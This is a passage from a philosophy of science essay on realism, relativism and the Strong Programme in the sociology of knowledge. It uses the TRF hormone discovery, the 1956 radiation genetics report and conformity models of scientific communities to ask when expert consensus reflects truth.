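In a 1989 paper, "NOA's Ark", Alan Musgrave replied that Fine's position is a form of realism. According to Sankey and Ginev's summary, Musgrave thinks Fine has described realism with the details left out, rather than an innocent attitude that scientists had before philosophers began to argue.

The case for this is good. Someone who takes "There are electrons" literally, and believes it because physicists have good evidence, believes what realists believe. The core position is therefore not common ground, since it includes the belief that van Fraassen recommends doing without. (Van Fraassen himself thought that minor changes would make Fine's view compatible with his own.)

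Fine's core position also seems to include the claim that the world is independent of us. Derek Turner, who modelled his view of the historical sciences on Fine's, argued for staying neutral on such metaphysical questions. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Todd Grantham objected in 2024 that Turner's argument would make us neutral even about whether ordinary objects depend on our minds, which is hard to reconcile with Fine's core position. If chairs don't depend on our minds, and we should accept electrons in the same way as chairs, then electrons don't depend on our minds either.

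Devitt argued that anyone who adopts naturalism about knowledge has to reject antirealism. *Taking science for granted* compares his argument with Fine's position and concludes that it establishes nothing beyond that position. A naturalist who trusts the evidence for electrons may thus be able to answer the charge of relativism about truth without first explaining the success of science. The realist still thinks that explaining this success gives him an additional reason to believe scientific theories, while Fine thinks the only reason to believe a theory is the particular evidence for it.

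Baron also tries to avoid the question of realism, for every academic discipline from physics to history. He proposes that results show what may and must be said about the world, rather than how the world is. This leaves open what "must" means. If the evidence obliges doctors to say that bacteria cause ulcers, then a whole profession can fail to say what it must. If only the rules of the discipline oblige them, then the specialists of 1970 said what they should have said, and we need another way to describe what was wrong with their view.

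### Rorty's solidarity

Good groups the criticisms of Fine's view into four problems, one of which is that the view collapses into one of the positions it was meant to replace. He concludes that Rorty's philosophy can solve them, but only by giving up much of the modesty that made Fine's view attractive.

In "Solidarity or Objectivity?" (1985) Rorty distinguished two ways people try to make sense of their lives. They can see themselves as contributing to a community, or as standing in relation to a reality beyond any community. Rorty wanted us to do without the second. On his view, to want objectivity is to want as much agreement as possible, among as many people as we can come to include in "us". He admired scientists for being curious, listening to their colleagues and using persuasion instead of force, but he did not think these habits put them in closer touch with reality than other people.

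Rorty denied that this made him a relativist. He pointed out that philosophers use the word for several views. He rejected the view that every belief is as good as every other, which he thought refuted itself, and the view that "true" means something different in each community. But he held that we can say nothing useful about truth or rationality beyond describing how our own society justifies beliefs. He called this ethnocentrism and argued that it can't be a relativist theory of truth because he had no theory of truth.

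Like Quine, Rorty speaks from inside his own community, and from there he can say that Galileo was right and Bellarmine was wrong. He can also say that the doctors of 1970 were wrong about ulcers, because we now have a better explanation of them. He can even say that we may be wrong today, since for him, calling a belief well justified but perhaps not true just means that somebody may come up with a better idea.

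The difficulty is the word "better". Putnam had insisted that a claim's warrant does not depend on whether most of one's peers would call it warranted. Rorty replied in 1993 that warrant is a sociological matter, which we find out by watching how a person's peers receive what she says. Suppose all the colleagues who saw Warren and Marshall's samples had dismissed them. On Rorty's account, their claim would have had no warrant at the time, however good the samples were. He could add that the claim became warranted when other doctors changed their minds, and that those doctors regard the change as an improvement. But members of a field whose views have started to follow financial interests may also regard their change as an improvement.

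Rorty replied that we should judge a change by whether we, as we are now, would recognise the people who have been through it as better versions of ourselves. Their own approval is not enough. We would not recognise the members of the corrupted field in this way, so we can condemn them. This allows Rorty to criticise a whole community, provided that "we" are not its members. If the corrupted community is our own, he can only hope that someone will persuade us. Marshall could do more than hope, because doctors could test his claim on patients.

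Habermas, quoted in Voparil's (2026) review of Rorty's critics, raised another difficulty. If we replace truth with "validity-for-us", he argued, we can no longer explain why anyone should seek agreement with people outside their own group. Rorty thought the habits of a liberal society, whose members happen to want to include outsiders, were explanation enough. Those habits may well be why many people seek such agreement. But on Rorty's view, members of a field who all agree and don't care what outsiders think just have different habits and are not making a mistake.

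The American pragmatist Richard Bernstein thought Rorty did not need to choose between solidarity and objectivity. According to Axtell, Bernstein saw this choice as a trace of what he called the Cartesian Anxiety, the fear that without fixed foundations there is only chaos. Bernstein agreed with Rorty that we have to start from our social practices of justification, but he refused to reduce truth to them. He drew on Peirce, who thought we experience the real as something that resists us. This seems a better position than Rorty's, because people who know they have no foundations can still notice when a treatment fails.

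### Ruttkamp-Bloem's naturalised realism

Ruttkamp-Bloem (2013), in *Re-enchanting Realism in Debate with Kyle Stanford*, still calls her view realism but changes what realism is about. She thinks realists lose the debate with Stanford because they explain the success of science by the approximate truth of individual theories, and any theory may turn out to have a better rival that nobody has thought of. She instead explains that success by the way scientists keep revising their theories. She calls a theory that has improved in this way "evolutionary progressive", which she defines by two conditions that a theory must meet at a given time.

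1. The theory is empirically adequate by the standards of that time, which include its experiments, instruments, methods of interpreting data and background theories, and it has become so because scientists adapted earlier versions of it in significant ways.
2. The theory causally refers to the relevant phenomena. Scientists have adapted its theoretical terms so that they refer to unobservable entities "that are taken to be the causes" of what they can observe.

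A theory that satisfies only the first clause deserves an instrumentalist attitude, which means using it to make predictions without believing what it implies about unobservable things. Once it also satisfies the second clause, we may begin to be realists about it. Ruttkamp-Bloem thinks virologists have already made this change for some viruses. This is a sensible description of how confidence grows, and it fits the selective realist's practice of judging each theory separately.

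Oddly, though, the first clause implies that a theory scientists got right at the first attempt could not be evolutionary progressive, because they would have had no earlier version to adapt. Ruttkamp-Bloem elsewhere lets us believe the parts of a theory that have survived new evidence unrevised, and her definition would be better if it allowed this too.

Her account of truth is more radical. She rejects the idea that successive theories get closer to a fixed truth. She thinks that scientists assemble truth as they revise and confirm their theories, and that it can break up and form a new pattern when the evidence changes. She compares this to building different structures from the same Lego blocks. She describes truth as warranted belief, and writes that truth "simply is the processes of science".

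She admits that this "may sound very relativist". She grants that in one sense truth is relative to science's best current methods, the quality of the current evidence and how scientists interpret it. But she thinks that in another sense it is not relative, because the methods and results of science are universally valid and apply to everything of the same nature in the same circumstances.

### Phlogiston and oxygen

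One of her own examples tests this reply well. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that burning things released phlogiston. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red powder that forms when mercury is heated in air, and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He took the gas to be air without phlogiston, which could therefore absorb a lot of phlogiston. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier concluded instead that burning things combine with this gas, and he named it oxygen. Ruttkamp-Bloem points out that Priestley led Lavoisier towards oxygen although he never gave up phlogiston. She considers this a case of "disjointed" continuity, in which a theory that refers to nothing still helps later scientists make a discovery.

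This seems right as history. But it is not clear what she should say about the truth of the claim that burning wood releases phlogiston. Suppose this was the best explanation chemists could give in 1770 with the methods they had. If truth is relative to the best methods currently available, the claim was true in 1770 and is false now.

The universal validity of scientific methods doesn't remove this problem. It implies that chemists in Stockholm and Paris would have obtained the same results in 1770, so truth does not vary from place to place. But she also needs to show that truth does not vary over time. Some results of eighteenth-century chemistry are valid at every date. For instance, mercury gains weight when it turns into the red powder. But such results are not relative to current methods. The claim about phlogiston did depend on the methods of its time, and it was not universally valid.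 Each half of her reply is therefore true of some results, but no result can be both universally valid and relative to current methods.

She also writes that the content of our truth claims may change, which can be read more sympathetically as saying only that scientists change their minds about what is true. On this reading, her view is not relativist about truth. She holds that scientists are fallible and that revision makes their beliefs better justified, and most realists would agree. But she must then give up the claim that assembled truth is a new kind of truth, since the chemists of 1770 were simply wrong about burning.

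Her second clause raises the same issue. Chemists took phlogiston to be the cause of burning. If that is enough for reference, "phlogiston" referred to something in 1770. Ruttkamp-Bloem says the term may refer to nothing, and she bases her account of reference on that of Psillos, for whom a term refers only if something in the world has the right causal role. If she follows Psillos, a whole community can be mistaken in believing that its theory satisfies the second clause. This is what a realist wants, but it means that the current state of inquiry does not settle whether a theory refers. She often puts words like "mistakes" and "misguided" in quotation marks, which suggests that she isn't entirely comfortable with either option.

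Her account is more helpful with a field that may be going wrong now. She thinks we can judge progress only in retrospect, so she offers no quick test, but she wants us to consider every available investigation of a subject, including work from other fields and incompatible schools. If one group revises its theories to please its funders, the findings of a group with different funders will count against it. This protection works only if such a group exists. The first clause measures a theory by the practices "in the area of investigation", so if everyone in the area has adopted the same bad practices, the theory will pass.

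### Scientific perspectives

Giere, whose earlier work on the cyclotron made him one of the best-known naturalistic realists, took a more cautious position in his 2006 book *Scientific Perspectivism*. He used colour vision as his model. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, but some have only two and can't tell certain reds from greens. Both groups see real differences between objects, but neither sees the objects independently of a point of view. Scientific instruments work in a similar way. A visible-light telescope and a gamma-ray telescope produce very different pictures of the Milky Way.

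Giere extended this to theories. He thought scientists can claim that, according to a well-confirmed theory, the world seems to be roughly a certain way, but not that any theory gives a complete and literally correct picture of it.

This wording makes it hard to say that a community was wrong. "According to the acid theory, bacteria play no part in ulcers" was true in 1970 and is still true, because it describes the theory, whereas the doctors of 1970 were making a claim about ulcers. Giere believed that some perspectives are better than others, as a better telescope shows more, but to say that the doctors were mistaken he has to return to the unqualified claim that his formula replaced.

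Anjan Chakravartty, a defender of realism, argued in 2010 that perspectivism is either harmless or wrong. Physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they calculate how it flows through a pipe, and as a collection of molecules when they explain how ink spreads in it. Chakravartty thinks such models describe different dispositions of the same thing, meaning how it behaves in different circumstances. Water does behave in both ways, he argues, and people with any perspective can know this. A gamma-ray telescope likewise gives partial information, but what it detects exists regardless of perspective. A realist can agree with a perspectivist who means only that our knowledge is partial, but Chakravartty sees no good argument for the claim that there are no facts beyond the perspectives.

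Michela Massimi, an Italian philosopher of science, answered in a series of papers and in her 2022 book *Perspectival Realism*. She holds that the facts do not depend on any perspective, but that people always come to know them from within one, with only the instruments, concepts and standards of their time and culture. She also rejects an assumption behind the dispute about models, that each model is meant to portray its object.

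Massimi's main example is the atomic nucleus. In the 1930s physicists compared it to a drop of liquid, whose particles constantly interact with their neighbours. In the shell model of 1949, each particle moves almost independently in its own orbit. The drop model helped to explain how nuclei split, and the shell model explained why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are especially stable. Taken as literal descriptions of the nucleus, the two models are inconsistent. She thinks that physicists used them to work out what might be possible in a nucleus, and learned about the nucleus by combining inferences from several such models.

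Chakravartty could still say that what physicists learned in this way are ordinary facts about nuclei. Massimi would probably not deny it, so they disagree less about truth than about how much the way we find it matters to philosophy. Massimi seems to have a point here, because a realist interested only in the resulting facts will not notice how a group's instruments and training limit what it can find.

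Because Massimi does not make truth relative, she can say that a whole community was wrong. She requires that a scientific claim be open to assessment by people with other perspectives, and that it still meet the standards of its own perspective when they assess it. The claim about phlogiston fails, and the claim about the red powder's weight passes. She can also apply the requirement today, by asking whether researchers with different methods reach the same result. But people with different perspectives may all overlook the same thing. In the decades before 1982, surgeons cut out ulcers, physiologists measured acid and psychiatrists asked patients about stress, but hardly any of them were looking for bacteria.

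## Social causes of scientific belief and the symmetry principle

Philosophers who ask whether scientists are right to agree have mostly left historians to explain why scientists agree. In the 1970s a group of sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, led by David Bloor and Barry Barnes, made that their main question. They were naturalists too, because they regarded scientific belief as a natural phenomenon and wanted to explain it scientifically. Good notes that naturalist philosophers agree with such sociologists that an accurate account of science has to include social and psychological factors. But Barnes and Bloor drew the relativist conclusion that naturalistic realists want to avoid.

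### Bloor's four tenets

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor set out what he called the Strong Programme. He objected to a division of labour that Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, had defended. According to Lohkivi (1998), in *Pursuing Consistency in Relativist Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, Lakatos thought that philosophers could explain the rational steps in the history of science by its internal logic, which left sociologists to explain the mistakes. Bloor proposed four tenets instead:

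1. Causality: sociologists should look for the conditions that bring about beliefs.
2. Impartiality: they should explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones.
3. Symmetry: they should explain both by the same types of cause.
4. Reflexivity: their explanations should also apply to sociology.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. A historian of medicine might explain the old belief that acid causes ulcers by doctors' training and the sale of antacids, but explain the later belief that bacteria cause them by the evidence. She would be impartial, since she explains both beliefs, but not symmetrical, since she explains them by different kinds of causes. A symmetrical historian would point out that the doctors who blamed acid also had evidence, since drugs against acid healed ulcers, and that most doctors who later blamed bacteria had done no experiments themselves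 and relied on colleagues they trusted. She could think that bacteria do cause ulcers, but she would not use this to explain why doctors came to believe it.

The symmetry principle doesn't imply that all beliefs are equally true, or that they have only social causes. In a passage quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, Bloor wrote that "there will be other types of causes apart from social ones". The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, in *Realism, Relativism, and Constructivism* (1991), describes a view that satisfies all of Bloor's four tenets without mentioning society, if reasons are causes. On this view, scientists always believe things because of their reasons, such as an observation or an argument. This explains false beliefs as well as true ones, because people can reason correctly from false premises.

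Bloor's demand for social causes is therefore an addition to the tenets. He defended it by arguing that people's social practices determine which reasons support which conclusions. Niiniluoto doubts that they always do, because a valid deduction preserves truth whatever a community thinks of it. He prefers a "Weak Programme", in which one explains a belief by the evidence and standards that scientists accepted, and a sociologist may then explain why they accepted them. This is a sensible compromise, though much of the interesting sociology lies in the second explanation. The doctors of 1970 reasoned well enough from the evidence most of them knew, but that does not explain why reports of bacteria in the stomach, which went back to 1899, had influenced them so little.

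### Why Barnes and Bloor thought naturalists should be relativists

Barnes and Bloor argued for relativism in a 1982 essay, "Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge". They began with their "equivalence postulate", that all beliefs are on a par in the causes of their credibility. Whether people believe in atoms or in witches, an investigator has to find out what makes the belief credible to them. Their teachers may have taught it, the authorities may support it, or it may serve somebody's interests.

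Barnes and Bloor imagined two tribes, each of which prefers its own beliefs and calls them true and reasonable. They held that relativists have preferences too, and usually share those of the people around them. But Barnes and Bloor saw no sense in the idea that some standards are really rational, rather than just locally accepted.

Against the objection that some reasons are good everywhere, Barnes and Bloor argued that a fact is a reason for a belief only against a background of other beliefs, which varies. They did not think logic was an exception. Almost everyone accepts that if P implies Q, and P is the case, then Q is the case, but anyone who tries to justify this rule ends up using it. Barnes and Bloor concluded that nobody can show the rule to be binding on everyone, so one should look for the causes of people's confidence in it, some of which may be biological.

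The equivalence postulate is good advice for a historian, but relativism doesn't follow from it. A clockmaker uses the same mechanics to explain a clock that keeps time and one that loses ten minutes a day, but the first is still the better clock. Likewise, two beliefs can equally need a causal explanation even if one came from a more reliable method. The argument about logic resembles the sceptical puzzle about rules, and Seidel's objection applies to it too, because the argument supports scepticism at least as well as relativism.

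The sociologist Pinch describes methodological relativism as the minimum his field needs for empirical work. Under this approach, sociologists studying a dispute don't use its outcome to explain it. They can follow this rule in their research and otherwise be realists.

### How TRF became a fact

The best-known study of this kind is *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979). The French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years in the 1970s at the Salk Institute in California, observing Roger Guillemin's laboratory as an anthropologist would. One chapter of the book covers the laboratory's most famous result. Small (2023), in *Is scientific knowledge socially constructed?*, points out that the decisive work on that result had ended six years before Latour arrived, so Latour and Woolgar had to rely on publications, documents and interviews.

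The result concerned a substance from the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Guillemin called it TRF, for thyrotropin releasing factor, and Andrew Schally, his former colleague and bitter rival, called it TRH. It makes the pituitary gland release a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Both men received a Nobel Prize in 1977, largely for finding its structure.

At first researchers disagreed about whether such a substance existed. Some thought that vasopressin, a known hormone, had the same effect, and *Science* rejected a paper by Guillemin for this reason as late as 1969. They also disagreed about what would count as proof. In 1963 Guillemin published fourteen conditions for claiming to have found a new releasing factor. To meet them, a laboratory needed expensive equipment and, as it turned out, millions of animal brains. Researchers in Czechoslovakia and England gave up partly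 because they could not compete. A Japanese researcher named Schibuzawa had already claimed to have isolated TRF, but others dismissed his evidence, although most of his claims were later found to be correct. Latour and Woolgar stress that Guillemin's decision to pursue the structure at any cost had changed what counted as good evidence.

The main dispute was whether TRF was a peptide, a chain of amino acids. In 1966 Guillemin's group reported that enzymes which normally break up peptides had failed to destroy TRF's activity, and suggested that it might not be a simple peptide. Schally had found equal amounts of three amino acids in his samples, but they made up only 30 per cent of the weight. He accepted Guillemin's suggestion. When he tested synthetic compounds of the three amino acids in every possible order, none worked, and he concluded that the rest of the molecule must be essential.

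Latour and Woolgar write that Schally would have found the structure in 1966 if he had not believed Guillemin. This is doubtful, because he would still have had to find out why his synthetic compounds did nothing.

By the end of 1968 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of this research, had begun to question whether the results justified the expense, and it summoned the researchers to a meeting in Tucson in January 1969. Guillemin's chemist, Roger Burgus, had just analysed a much purer sample, and he reported there that the same three amino acids made up 80 per cent of it. Schally remembered thinking that he had been on the right track all along.

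Burgus retested the six possible orders, and again none of them worked. He then treated each compound with a chemical that adds a group of atoms to one end, and one of the six became active. The treatment had accidentally bent the end of this chain into a ring, and the ring made it active. The compound was still weaker than natural TRF until chemists modified the other end as well.

The two groups still disagreed. Guillemin's group saw slight differences between this compound and natural TRF, and in a July 1969 paper they denied that it was TRF. On 6 November Schally's group announced that it was, after comparing the two by chromatography, which separates substances by how far they travel through a material. Guillemin's group did not accept this as proof and used a mass spectrometer, which breaks up molecules and weighs the fragments. They found no significant difference between the natural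 and the synthetic substance, and published the result six days after Schally's paper.

From then on researchers wrote simply that TRF is this compound. Other laboratories ordered it from chemical companies, and most took no interest in how it was discovered.

### Whether the molecule explains the agreement

According to Latour and Woolgar, researchers have only statements and instrument readings to work with while a dispute lasts. Once it is over, they distinguish the statement from the object it describes. They then reverse the order and treat the object as the reason people made the statement. Latour and Woolgar argue that historians must not do the same, since nobody can appeal to the real structure of the hormone TRF until the dispute about it is over. They do not deny that facts and reality exist, but they regard reality's independence of us as "the consequence of scientific work rather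 than its cause".

This is right as advice about method. In 1967 nobody could look up the structure of TRF to see who was winning, and a historian who says that Burgus succeeded because he was right has not explained how he succeeded. But people often discover a cause after its effects. Someone who hears a knock may learn only on opening the door that a neighbour caused it. Kuukkanen reads Latour as denying only that we have independent access to reality. On that reading, reality can still have been a cause of the agreement.

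Niiniluoto thinks a substance that controls metabolism was in animal bodies all along, and that its presence explains why the researchers could agree on its structure. We explain palaeontologists' agreement about dinosaurs in the same way, by the animals that left the fossils. He adds that people are responsible for what they make, so if scientists made the things they discover, those who identified HIV would be to blame for the infections it causes, including those that occurred before they identified it.

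Latour and Woolgar include experiments in the process that leads to agreement, so both explanations have to deal with the same experiments. Their account explains the results less well. Guillemin's group could not control which of the six treated compounds would act on the test animals, and only one did. We would expect this if natural TRF is a chain of amino acids in the same order as in that compound, with a ring at one end. If an explanation may not mention the structure of TRF, it leaves unexplained why one compound worked and five did not.

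Niiniluoto's explanation also covers the mistaken belief, which both groups accepted for about two years, that TRF was probably not a simple peptide. Latour and Woolgar treat this as a fact that later stopped being one. A realist can explain that the researchers believed it because their samples were full of impurities and the ring protected the molecule from some of the enzymes. This explanation is symmetrical because the same molecule helped to cause both the false belief of 1966 and the true belief of 1969.

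But the molecule was the same for both groups in the summer of 1969, so it can't explain why Schally's group was moving towards accepting a structure that Guillemin's group rejected. Bloor made this point in a 1999 paper criticising Latour, using a dispute from the early twentieth century. The American physicist Robert Millikan concluded from experiments on tiny droplets that electric charge comes in units of one size, while his Austrian rival Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges. If there are electrons, they influenced the beliefs of both men, so they can't explain why the two disagreed. To explain the disagreement over TRF, one has to look at how much proof each group demanded and how badly each wanted to be first.

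Bloor's argument is sound for differences between people who face the same evidence. It applies less well to changes in belief over time, because the samples of 1969 were much purer than those of 1966, so the researchers' instruments responded more to the molecule and less to everything else. A historian who leaves out the molecule can report that purer samples changed people's minds, but she can't explain why they did.

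Small proposes another alternative to social construction. He estimates how strongly the researchers would have expected each piece of evidence if a hypothesis were correct and if it were not. He then combines these estimates using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The probability that TRF is a simple peptide starts at 0.63 and falls to 0.19 after the enzymes fail, the samples turn out to be mostly something else and the synthetic compounds do nothing. The probability that there is a ring at one end later reaches 0.84. He concludes that social factors can speed up or slow down the search for evidence, but don't affect how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis.

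These are Small's own estimates, so they don't prove that the researchers reasoned in this way, but they do suggest that the mistake of 1966 was reasonable. A constructivist might point out that the calculation uses only the researchers' judgments and no facts about the molecule itself. That is true, so Small's account of why the evidence persuaded people needs Niiniluoto's account of why there was such evidence.

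Two pieces of evidence might seem stronger than they are. Guillemin's results from sheep and Schally's from pigs were not fully independent, because Schally had largely copied Guillemin's methods. Guillemin also claimed that someone had passed the idea for the final structure from one group to the other at a meeting in June 1969, which Schally denied. The spectrometer showed that the compound was in the purified extract, but not that it has a function in living animals. Latour and Woolgar noted in 1979 that nobody had yet established this, and that TRF might still turn out to be an artefact. In 1997 Masanobu Yamada and colleagues reported that mice without the gene for the hormone have underactive thyroids. TRF is therefore not an artefact, and Niiniluoto's explanation is stronger now than when he gave it.

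Latour and Woolgar also responded to evidence from outside the laboratory. They argued that a result holds only where people have set up the right test, so a hospital has to become partly a laboratory before anyone there can confirm it. They are right that confirming a result requires a test, but a mouse's thyroid can fail whether or not anyone tests its blood.

### Lewens on symmetry and reliability

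Tim Lewens, a British philosopher of science, argued in "Realism and the Strong Program" (2005) that a realist can accept the symmetry principle. The same kind of cause can produce mostly true beliefs in one setting and mostly false ones in another. A symmetrical account of what caused a belief therefore doesn't settle whether the belief is justified. For a realist who thinks reliability justifies beliefs, justification also depends on how reliably that kind of cause produces true beliefs in the circumstances.

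In the TRF case, Schally gave up the right hypothesis in 1966 partly because he trusted Guillemin's laboratory. Researchers elsewhere accepted the structure of TRF in 1970 because they trusted the same laboratory and its rival. A sociologist can explain both beliefs by trust in a respected source. But trust misled only Schally, because in 1966 Guillemin's laboratory was drawing conclusions from very impure samples, whereas by 1970 it had compared the natural and synthetic substances with the best instrument available.

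Trusting a laboratory with impure samples and trusting one with pure samples can count as the same kind of cause or as different kinds, depending on how finely one describes them. If the description is fine enough, reliable and unreliable causes will always differ in kind, and the symmetry principle will be false. If it is coarse enough, the principle will be true but will leave out what a realist most wants to know, which is whether the causes were reliable. It is probably best to take the principle as a rule about where to begin. The historian should first ask the same questions about every belief, and can then ask which of the causes were reliable.

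Lewens's argument doesn't refute Barnes and Bloor's relativism, because they could still say that counting reliability as justification is one more local habit. But they can't support this by pointing to symmetry, since a realist can accept symmetry too.

### Whether the sociology of knowledge refutes itself

Critics have often objected that the Strong Programme undermines itself. If social causes produce all scientific beliefs, they also produced Bloor's belief in the Strong Programme, so nobody has any reason to accept it.

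Bloor agreed, as the reflexivity tenet requires, that his own beliefs had social causes. But he denied that this is a reason to reject them. It would be one only if beliefs with social causes had to be mistaken or unfounded, as his critics assume. Most people believe that the earth goes round the sun because a teacher told them so, and they are right. This seems to answer the critics fully, as far as the tenets are concerned.

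Lohkivi explains why the standard paradox doesn't affect Bloor. The paradox arises for someone who says that all truth is relative to a culture, because they have to admit that this statement may be false in another culture. Bloor says that all scientific knowledge has causes, so he only has to admit that this piece of knowledge has causes too. He could avoid the paradox because he used "knowledge" for beliefs that a group has "collectively endorsed", whether or not they are true. In his sense, the doctors of 1970 knew that bacteria do not cause ulcers. This usage is harmless if everyone remembers the definition, but it could easily lead people to think that the doctors were not mistaken.

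Barnes and Bloor's relativism is a further claim, but it is about justification, and Putnam's argument works only against relativism about truth. Their case for it may be good only by local standards, but this is a minor problem because they were writing for people who accept scientific standards.

Harry Collins, who led a similar programme at the University of Bath, wrote that the natural world has a "small or nonexistent role" in the construction of scientific knowledge. Niiniluoto asks why we should then think that the social world has much influence on what sociologists conclude about scientists. Bloor can avoid this question because he counts the world among the causes of belief, but Collins can do so only by saying that he meant a rule for doing research, not a claim about the world.

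Niiniluoto raises a similar problem for anyone who claims there are no facts until a laboratory constructs them. If a laboratory constructed the fact about TRF, then its having done so is also a fact, which some other laboratory must have constructed. Either this goes on forever or some facts don't need a laboratory. Latour and Woolgar can escape the problem if their rule is only a precaution for historians, but then it doesn't support the idea that agreement makes the facts.

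Bloor has suggested a social cause for the Edinburgh sociologists' agreement with one another. In an interview with Briatte (2007), he said that David Edge, who made the appointments there, was a radio astronomer by training and probably picked people who shared his preference for causal explanation. If Edge did choose them in this way, their agreement is hardly evidence that the Strong Programme is right, though this is no reason to think it wrong, because Edge may have had good judgement.

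## How a profession can agree for reasons other than truth

Natural scientists choose their colleagues, as Edge did at Edinburgh. They also train their successors, review one another's papers and decide who gets grants. Any of these practices can lead a field to agree on something its evidence doesn't support. In professional adaptation, researchers fit what they say or believe to the rewards, training and pressures of their profession, whatever the evidence shows.

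### Four routes to agreement

Suppose nearly all back surgeons recommend an operation that does no good. Some once doubted it but stopped because everyone they admired performed it. Others still doubt it but keep quiet because they rely on colleagues to send them patients. Several sceptics never became back surgeons because training hospitals preferred applicants who were keen to operate. The youngest surgeons learned to think of back pain as something to repair, and it doesn't occur to them that most patients would recover if left alone.

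An outsider sees the same unanimity in each case, but some causes are easier to detect than others. An anonymous survey would reveal the silent doubters, and someone could find the unsuccessful applicants and ask what they think. But surgeons who have never thought of an alternative can't report it, so a blind spot that comes from training is very hard to discover from inside the profession.

These influences need not lead to error. A surgeon who gives up his doubts because his colleagues don't share them may be right to think they know something he doesn't. Training teaches people to notice what others miss, and hospitals have to choose their staff somehow. The influences amount to professional adaptation only if they would have produced the same agreement no matter how patients fared.

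### Agreement that is not knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller describes three ways a consensus can fall short of knowledge and proposes conditions for trusting one. He thinks a group holds a view when its members are jointly committed to letting it stand as the group's position, even if not all of them believe it.

The members of a profession may be right by luck. Someone who looks at a stopped watch at a moment when it happens to be right has a true belief, but would have been wrong at almost any other moment. If surgeons adopt an operation because a famous surgeon invented it, and it happens to work, they are right by the same kind of luck.

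Members of a profession may also agree on a falsehood through what Miller calls epistemic misfortune. They do their best, but the available evidence is misleading, they share a prejudice that affects how they judge it, or different biases lead them to the same false belief. Miller reserves the term for people who have almost no chance of correcting themselves. The doctors of 1970 don't fit this neatly. Their evidence misled them about ulcers, but the profession corrected itself within about fifteen years of Warren and Marshall's discovery, so it seems better to treat misfortune as a matter of degree.

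Finally, researchers may know that a view falls short of knowledge and agree to present it anyway, perhaps to influence policy, attract money or protect their standing. Miller calls this a non-cognitive consensus. Such researchers would probably have agreed whether or not the view was true.

These categories don't match the four routes one to one. If a profession selects people who favour a certain view, their agreement is lucky if the view is true and misled if it is false. Only a non-cognitive consensus requires its members to know what they are doing, and they are most likely to maintain it by staying silent.

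### The radiation report of 1956

Miller takes his example of a non-cognitive consensus from John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In the mid-1950s, amid public concern about fallout from nuclear weapons tests, a panel of leading geneticists advised the US National Academy of Sciences on how much radiation people should receive. In findings published in 1956 as part of *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, they concluded that any dose can cause mutations and that nearly all detectable mutations are harmful. They nevertheless recommended limiting people's average exposure from sources such as X-rays and fallout to 10 roentgens by the age of 30.

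As Miller summarises Beatty's account, the report masked major disagreements about safe ranges. The geneticists worried that physicists would claim the subject unless geneticists presented a united front. They also believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes a more general explanation from Beatty, that experts without a good record on a question of public concern may need to play down their disagreements to win the public's confidence.

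The panel disclosed some of its uncertainty. It wrote that the dose needed to double the natural rate of mutation was almost certainly between 5 and 150 roentgens, and might well be between 30 and 80. It also admitted that geneticists measured the harm in different ways. Six members had estimated how many mutant genes the next generation would inherit if everyone in the United States received 10 roentgens. Their best estimates were all fairly close to 5 million, but each thought the true figure might be ten times higher or lower, and some of their colleagues did not find the calculation very meaningful. Yet the panel insisted throughout that all geneticists reached the same basic conclusions. According to Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, it withheld how far its members disagreed, for instance about how uncertain the results were and how to calculate them.

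Readers therefore couldn't tell where the geneticists agreed because of the evidence and where they agreed for the sake of appearances. Their view that radiation causes harmful mutations rested on many experiments with animals and plants, and they would very likely have held it without any pressure to seem united. But the limit of 10 roentgens depended on weighing genetic harm against the benefits of X-rays and nuclear power. The panel admitted that science could not settle how to weigh them, so even complete and sincere agreement would not have made the limit a scientific finding.

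Dellsén thinks experts who hide their disagreements also hide evidence in their favour. A group that agrees on an unjustified theory probably agrees too easily, so we would expect it to agree on related questions too. Open disagreement about some questions in a field is therefore a reason to trust the experts on the questions where they agree, though other reasons may outweigh it. The argument is good, but it applies to reasonable outsiders, and the geneticists of 1956 feared people who would take any disagreement as a sign of incompetence.

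### Going along with colleagues

A single case can't show how much such pressures matter in general, partly because historians seldom know what researchers would have concluded without them. Some philosophers and social scientists therefore study imaginary communities, where they can decide in advance what is true and see how often the members come to agree on it.

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) begins with the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis. About 10 per cent of the women in his Vienna clinic were dying of childbed fever, compared with 3 or 4 per cent in the clinic next door, where midwives trained. In 1847 he made his students wash their hands, and the death rate fell sharply, but other doctors rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor suspect that one reason was a wish to conform with their colleagues.

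In the main version of the model, ten researchers choose between treatment A, which works half the time, and treatment B, which works 55 per cent of the time. None of them knows that B is better. In each round, every researcher tries the treatment she prefers five times and honestly reports the results to the colleagues she is connected to. They all then revise their estimates using Bayes's theorem.

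Weatherall and O'Connor add a wish to conform. If *a* of a researcher's colleagues used A in the last round and *b* of them used B, the value of A to her is

*k*(*a* − *b*) + her estimate of A's success rate.

The formula for the value of B is the same, with *a* and *b* swapped. She uses whichever treatment has the higher value. The number *k* measures how much she cares about doing as her colleagues do.

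Suppose she has four colleagues who all use A, and she correctly estimates the success rates at 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B. If *k* is 0.005, A is worth 0.52 to her and B is worth 0.53, so she uses B. If *k* is 0.01, A is worth 0.54 and B only 0.51, so she uses A although she believes B is better, and her colleagues get no new evidence about B from her.

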